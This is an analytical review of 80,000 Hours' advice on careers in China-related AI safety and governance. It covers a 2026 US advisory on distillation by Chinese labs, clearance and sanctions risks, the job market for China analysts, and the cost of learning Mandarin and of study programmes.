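The 2026 revision does not cover an accusation that three American security agencies made in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying the abilities of American models through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Distillation is a common and legitimate technique, but the agencies said these companies used it in breach of the American companies' terms, and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The Chinese companies allegedly sent millions of requests, some through a grey market of intermediaries that hid where the requests came from.

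The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is good evidence that the companies put great effort into copying, but not of how much their progress depended on it. The agencies are also careless about dates. They say DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. They may have meant later updates of R1 and V3. The mistake doesn't refute the accusation, but it is a reason to be cautious about the details.

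The nine employers in the 2026 revision include four of the six accused companies, as well as Huawei and SenseTime. American authorities have therefore restricted or publicly accused six of the nine. The other three are Tencent, Baidu and RealAI, and anyone considering them should check other American lists too.

The advisory's three immediate recommendations are that American AI companies detect the copying, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share intelligence about those copiers. The recommendations impose no penalty on people who work for an accused company, so the consequences for individuals are guesswork. A safety researcher might be asked to train a model on data of doubtful origin, or to study a model whose behaviour was partly copied from another company's model. An American company that believes its model was copied might hesitate to hire that person later.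 The advisory could also make work harder for policy advisers at Western companies, who may have to arrange joint research with the same labs their colleagues are trying to block.

### Clearances, vetting and sanctions

Only American citizens can get a US security clearance, and significant ties with China can disqualify them. Helen Toner of CSET has suggested that long stays in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, could make a clearance harder to get. But the US government's Boren Awards, for students who want to work in federal government, list China as a preferred place to study. 80,000 Hours also mentions Matthew Pottinger, who spent seven years as a journalist in Beijing and later became deputy national security adviser. His case shows that someone can get a clearance after a long stay in China, but he left in 2005, when US-China relations were much better.

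ChinaTalk considers the effect on any one applicant impossible to know, though time in China on a recognised academic programme is probably a little safer than freelancing. Schneider was more pessimistic in the original 2022 guide, ChinaTalk's *China Policy*, where he wrote that recent time in China was a barrier, particularly since investigators had found it very hard to verify anything after the pandemic. He left this sentence out of the revised guide, perhaps because checks have become easier, though he doesn't say so and other evidence suggests they haven't. 80,000 Hours cites the law firm Nixon Peabody, which noticed a sharp rise in investigations of researchers with ties to China in early 2025.

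The review warns that since September 2020 Britain has required security vetting for students from certain countries, including China, who want to take postgraduate courses in AI and other sensitive subjects. 80,000 Hours kept this warning unchanged in 2026. The rule could affect the people 80,000 Hours hopes will build up their skills abroad before returning to a Chinese lab. In China, studying abroad for more than six months may also disqualify someone from certain public jobs, such as police posts.

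Analysts in Europe risk being sanctioned by China. On 22 March 2021 it sanctioned ten Europeans and four institutions, including the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on the country (MERICS, 2021). Those sanctioned can't travel to China or do business there, which is a serious handicap for anyone whose job is to understand the country.

DW reported in spring 2025 that China had lifted the sanctions on the European Parliament's human rights subcommittee and on five members of the parliament. The institute remained under sanctions, according to Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025). OpenSanctions, an unofficial database, also lists the institute as a target, but without a date. The sanctions on the institute probably still stand in late 2026, although the latest dated evidence is from May 2025.

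### Is there really strong demand for China analysts?

In both versions, 80,000 Hours says demand for China expertise is growing in the West, and counts this as a reason the path has good backup options. People who work in the field describe a much harder job market. ChinaTalk warns that there are more would-be policy analysts than jobs, and that even experts on Chinese technology, a fashionable subject, may struggle to find work. Schneider guesses only about thirty people outside government analyse Chinese technology at think tanks and research firms. If they stay ten years on average, about three of these jobs open each year.

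The estimate of thirty appears in both the 2022 guide and the revised one, so Schneider may not have counted again. But he had a wider view of the market than most. In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, written with Pradyumna Prasad, he drew on more than 250 recorded interviews with people who study China. He estimated that think tanks and similar firms had only about 25 full-time openings a year for people under 26, across all China-related subjects. Many new graduates with master's degrees first had to intern for six months or more, for the minimum wage at best.

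Readers' comments on the ChinaTalk guide mostly agree. Someone who had just become a China policy analyst in Beijing wrote that the supply of talent "far exceeds the demand". A journalist who had lived in China for 20 years had seen people struggle to build a career elsewhere after staying too long. The journalist added that employers may say they want China knowledge, but they really want another skill with China knowledge on top. These are anecdotes from people who chose to comment. Still, 80,000 Hours sponsored the revised guide and Schneider accepts its argument that China analysts are important, so neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

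A country can need more China experts and still have too few jobs for them. Schneider and Prasad argue that the work is badly neglected and that donors should pay for more junior posts. If lack of money is the main constraint, funding another post adds a whole person's work, whereas another applicant mostly displaces someone almost as good. More funding may still not create enough junior posts. A reviewer with almost a decade of experience at a Washington think tank told them that little funding reaches junior staff, because organisations prefer to spend it on senior scholars and research trips.

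Foreigners have a harder time getting these jobs. ChinaTalk says it is "near impossible" for a non-American to find an employer in Washington policy work who will sponsor a visa. 80,000 Hours expects only a small fraction of the think-tank jobs it has in mind to require a security clearance, so a Chinese citizen could be legally eligible for most of them and still have almost no chance of getting one.

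All this evidence is about policy analysis, mainly in the US. Safety researchers with strong technical skills can choose from many other employers, so the claim about good backup options is much more convincing for them than for policy analysts.

### Routes it did not investigate

Both versions end the list of jobs with several routes that 80,000 Hours thinks could be valuable but has not investigated in detail. They include advising the American, British or EU governments on China and technology, and working on science policy inside the Chinese government. Others are jobs in international organisations, Chinese chip and cloud computing companies, philanthropy, journalism and academic work on relations between great powers. One suggested workplace, the UN Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation, had already delivered its final report in 2019. Working for a Chinese chip company is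 risky for anyone who may later want to work in the US, because much of the US-China dispute is about chips.

Government work is the most important gap. American and Chinese officials are now negotiating directly about AI, and the people who prepare them for those meetings may have more influence than any outside analyst. Two ChinaTalk contributors offer a little guidance. Gerard DiPippo, a former CIA analyst, says the agency seems to want technical or economic expertise more than regional knowledge, which is easier to learn on the job. Kelsey Broderick warns that analysts in the US government have to work towards the administration's China policy, which she describes as competitive and antagonistic. Someone who joins to promote cooperation may therefore spend much of their time working against it.

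## How does it advise people to prepare?

In both the 2022 text and the 2026 revision, 80,000 Hours describes a suitable person as someone who speaks Mandarin and English well, can see things from another culture's perspective, makes contacts easily and has good judgement. French or German could also help with work between China and the EU. Most of the practical advice on preparing is in the 2018 guide and in 80,000 Hours' *Experience with an emerging power (especially China)*, a page about learning to work with countries such as China and India.

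### Who is likely to be good at this?

80,000 Hours thinks empathy across cultures is particularly hard to maintain when colleagues have none for people in the other country. It advises people in that position to resist adopting their colleagues' attitudes and to keep practising cognitive empathy, which means understanding how others think without necessarily agreeing with them. It also warns that working for a think tank with a strongly anti-China reputation may make it much harder to work on coordination afterwards.

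Fifteen researchers who study China gave more concrete advice in interviews with members of the effective altruism movement around 2022. Twelve worked at universities and three at think tanks, mostly in the Netherlands, Denmark and Britain. They specialized in fields such as history, law and politics rather than AI. The group isn't representative, because the interviewers found most of them through their own contacts and universities.

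Many interviewees warned against treating China as a single actor, since the Communist Party alone has more than 90 million members. One was tired of students who use Confucianism to explain whatever Chinese people do, without any data. Another criticised the assumption that China must follow Europe's route from prosperity to multi-party politics. Some said that everyone who wants access to China censors themselves, while one had faced pressure the other way, from an editor who wanted a chapter to be more critical of China than the evidence justified.

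80,000 Hours says that networking matters most for policy jobs and can be slow. One interviewee spent the first half of a year's fieldwork in China getting access to people before conducting any interviews. Another pointed out that many important connections in government begin between people who share a dormitory for four years, which foreigners will never have done with future Chinese officials. ChinaTalk's 2022 guide recommends approaching people with questions about their published work before asking for career advice. It also warns readers about unexpected LinkedIn messages and supposed Chinese think-tank staff who offer money for research.

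80,000 Hours says good judgement includes recognising when information could be dangerous and knowing when to listen to someone whose judgement is better. It is hard to assess in oneself, because people with poor judgement are unlikely to notice it. The page on emerging powers sensibly suggests asking colleagues and people who know the country well for feedback.

That page also offers the closest thing to a real test of fit, which is to spend a month studying in the country or doing a short project there. After one or two years, someone on track should have the beginnings of a strong local network, near-fluency in the language or something equally impressive, a fairly stable and relevant job, and some knowledge of a global problem. 80,000 Hours says it knows only a few people who have seriously tried this and isn't sure what success looks like. Someone who already reads Chinese can test their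 fit more easily by following ChinaTalk's suggestion to publish translations with a short commentary. Anyone who finds this tedious after a few weeks probably wouldn't enjoy being a China analyst.

### How long does Chinese take, and what does it cost?

In the 2018 guide, 80,000 Hours estimates that an English speaker who studies full time and effectively can hold a conversation in Mandarin after 6–18 months. The formal written Chinese used in business takes at least several years. The page on emerging powers gives a single figure of about 18 months for languages like Chinese.

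The US Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats, allows about 2,200 class hours to reach a professional level of speaking and reading in Mandarin, compared with 575–600 for French or Spanish. A typical university course in China has three hours of classes a day. At five days a week with no holidays, that is about 1,170 hours in 18 months, little more than half the institute's figure. So 18 months of ordinary classes may be enough for conversation, but probably not for reading policy documents with ease.

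Benjamin Todd, who co-wrote the guide, says he learned two to three times faster than is typical by living in China, trying to speak only Chinese, and spending as much time as possible in one-to-one conversation. He also used a spaced-repetition app, which repeats words at growing intervals to help learners remember them, and concentrated on common words and those he often needed. If he is right about the speed, his method would close the gap with the diplomats' figure, but this is one keen learner's estimate of his own progress. He suggests starting with a university course and later switching entirely to private lessons. Specialist programmes such as CET and IUP cost more but have small classes, and their students promise to speak only Chinese.

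The guide puts classes at $300–500 a month and living expenses in Beijing or Shanghai at about $1,200. For 18 months, this gives:

- Lower estimate: 18 × ($300 + $1,200) = $27,000
- Higher estimate: 18 × ($500 + $1,200) = $30,600

Living in a cheaper city such as Xi'an or Wuhan could halve the living expenses and cut the total to roughly $16,000–20,000. These figures rely on sources from about 2017 and leave out flights, insurance and the salary the student could have earned at home. Longer courses cost less per week. At Beijing Language and Culture University, a year's course cost about $3,500, while four weeks cost about $530.

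Teaching English is a way to get paid while learning. 80,000 Hours quotes salaries of $15,000–30,000 a year plus accommodation, sometimes for only four hours of work a day, but it thinks the job builds less useful skills and contacts than the alternatives.

80,000 Hours is inconsistent about how much Chinese is enough. On the emerging-powers page, it says the best routes to impact probably require enough fluency to write a newspaper article on biotechnology, but further down it says that learning to write Chinese "isn't clearly worth it". The second remark doesn't seem to be only about writing characters by hand, because the 2018 guide has the same doubt about formal written Chinese, which a newspaper article requires.

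The Chinese language skills a person needs probably depend on the job. A governance researcher at a Chinese think tank has to write reports in Chinese. An analyst in Washington has to read a great deal of Chinese but writes in English, and a safety researcher in Shanghai may need conversational Chinese most. The review would have been better with separate targets for speaking, reading and writing.

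### Does machine translation change the answer?

Nearly all the interviewees thought Mandarin was important for most research on China. One said English sources are enough to understand existing scholarship, but adding to it almost always requires Chinese. They disagreed about how good a researcher's Chinese needs to be. One wanted researchers to understand spoken Chinese at a professional level, while another thought everyday conversation plus the specialist vocabulary of one's field was enough. A third said advanced Chinese wasn't necessary, because few people could study China if it were. Some of this disagreement comes from their subjects, since historians mostly need to read Chinese and anthropologists mostly need to speak it.

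These people spent years learning Chinese or built careers around it, so they have some reason to value it. ChinaTalk jokes that everybody in the field, including those who speak no Chinese, considers their own level the minimum for writing credibly about China. It also says that advanced Chinese is "not a golden ticket" to a job for people who lack research and writing skills.

Most of the interviewees were sceptical of machine translation. One used it regularly to skim documents, but still needed enough Chinese to pick the right keywords and notice odd translations. Another worried that meaning always changes in translation. The interviewers concluded that language can't be neatly separated from the background knowledge a researcher needs to ask good questions.

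Translation software is much better now than it was in 2022, which weakens the complaint about odd results. Better translation is less help to a reader who doesn't know which ministry's documents matter, or who hopes a Chinese scientist will speak frankly over dinner. It also does less to replace the benefit Schneider later claimed for fluency, that an analyst who has it knows where to look and what to believe. These arguments are reasonable, but better evidence would come from giving the same policy questions to analysts who read Chinese and analysts who don't, with both groups using current AI. 80,000 Hours cites no such comparison. Until somebody does one, it seems sensible for a Western beginner to learn speaking and reading first and leave formal writing until a job requires it.

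### What should people study?

In 2022, 80,000 Hours recommended that technical people study at top graduate schools and work at leading AI safety companies and labs anywhere in the world. The 2026 revision adds publishing in the best journals and conferences, and also accepts experience at a major technology company. Those who want to join a Chinese university lab can build contacts by working with sympathetic labs in China and with Chinese professors abroad.

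The advice for Chinese think tanks has changed more. In 2022, the review considered graduates of top schools of science and technology policy the best candidates. By 2026, 80,000 Hours thought that the people with the best chance of getting the most influential jobs would have studied at a leading Chinese university such as Peking, Tsinghua or Renmin. Employers typically prefer a first degree in computer science, AI or electronic engineering to one in the humanities, and a postgraduate degree in public policy makes a candidate stronger still.

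A Chinese student who is good at both research and policy has to choose between them fairly early. Going abroad for a doctorate is good preparation for a technical career, but it takes the student away from the classmates who will later work in ministries. It may also rule out a few public-sector jobs.

For work at Western think tanks, both versions suggest studying international relations, China studies or security studies, along with Mandarin. ChinaTalk recommends adding a second speciality, such as data science or energy policy, because it thinks China generalists are disappearing. It also says that someone with a technical degree who understands policy debates can quickly say something new. Its example is Justin Sherman, who was writing for major publications as a third-year undergraduate.

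The interviewees described a similar choice within universities. Scholars in Chinese studies learn the language, history and culture in depth, while political scientists and sociologists learn methods they can apply to any country. Several interviewees said the political scientists and sociologists get more funding and publish more easily. One Chinese studies scholar regretted that so many years spent on China had left them with a weaker grounding in methods. Few people have time to master both, which is a good reason to work in pairs.

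80,000 Hours generally advises choosing the highest-ranked university over one in China, because there are many other ways to spend time in the country. This advice makes sense for a machine learning student but is less convincing for someone whose main qualification will be knowledge of China, particularly now that so few Westerners have studied there.

### Who might pay for it?

80,000 Hours mentions these sources of money and training across the two versions of the review, the 2018 guide and the emerging-powers page:

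| Programme | What it offers | Who it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarzman Scholars | A fully funded one-year master's at Tsinghua | Chinese and foreign graduates |
| Yenching Academy | A year at Peking University, with more humanities courses | Chinese and foreign graduates |
| Johns Hopkins–Tsinghua dual degree | International relations at both universities | People who want a Western credential and time in China |
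| Rhodes Scholarship | Study at Oxford, with about five places a year for mainland China and Hong Kong | Chinese citizens |
| China Oxford Scholarship | Up to 20 postgraduate places at Oxford | Students from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau |
| Boren Awards | Support for learning languages and cultures | American students aiming for federal jobs |
| GovAI | Fellowships and internships | People entering AI governance |
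| Coefficient Giving and the Center on Long-Term Risk | Grants for relevant study and training | People preparing for work on AI governance |

Schwarzman and Yenching are extremely competitive, and applicants need strong grades and some impressive achievement outside their studies. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker. 80,000 Hours changed only that name in this part of its advice in 2026. The review gives no amounts, deadlines or eligibility rules for the grants or for GovAI's fellowships. Terms change from year to year, so applicants should check with each programme that it is open to them before making plans.

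80,000 Hours notes on its emerging-powers page that often only citizens can fund charities, research and scholarships in China. Someone living in Beijing should therefore check whether they can legally accept a grant from an American foundation before applying for one.

80,000 Hours' claim on the same page that about 20% of all American students in China are Schwarzman Scholars needs correcting. Twenty percent of the 2023/24 count of American students would be about 350 people in one highly selective programme, compared with 94 using the previous year's count. The claim probably dates from the pandemic, when, as ChinaTalk noted, the programme had the connections to get its students into China and almost nobody else could go.

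### How many Americans still study in China?

Open Doors' *China Fact Sheet 2025* (2026) counts 1,749 American students in China in 2023/24, up from 469 the year before but down 85% from 11,639 in 2018/19. In 2023/24, 277,398 Chinese students were in the US. Open Doors, an annual survey of student exchange, counts people who study abroad for academic credit, so it may miss Americans who take a whole degree at a Chinese university.

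China's universities are still generally open to foreigners. The country had 380,000 international students in 2024–25, according to an education official quoted in *China attracts 380,000 international students in 2024-2025* (汪, 2026). The number of Americans has fallen partly because of conditions in the United States, according to a US-China Education Trust study reported in The PIE News' *US to face “critical shortage” of expertise on China* (2026). The federal government has sharply cut funding for China programmes, including Fulbright exchanges. 80,000 Hours recommends one of these exchanges as a prestigious way to teach English. After the pandemic, many universities either never reopened their programmes in China or moved them to Taiwan. Students also stay away because they fear that time in China would hurt a future application for security clearance, although the trust's director,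 Rosie Levine, knows of no clear evidence that it does.

Levine adds that the government can't find enough Americans with first-hand experience of China to fill its relevant offices. This shortage could exist alongside the crowded market for think-tank analysts, since there may be plenty of people who can write about China but few who have lived there recently. If so, a year in China is worth more to a beginner now than it was in 2018, when more than 11,000 other Americans were doing the same.

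Taiwan is the obvious alternative. It received a record number of American students in 2024/25 (Childs 2026, *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students*), and ChinaTalk recommended it in 2022 for its many scholarships. Students can learn excellent Mandarin in Taipei, but they will have far fewer chances to meet the researchers and officials in Beijing they would mostly work with in a coordination career.
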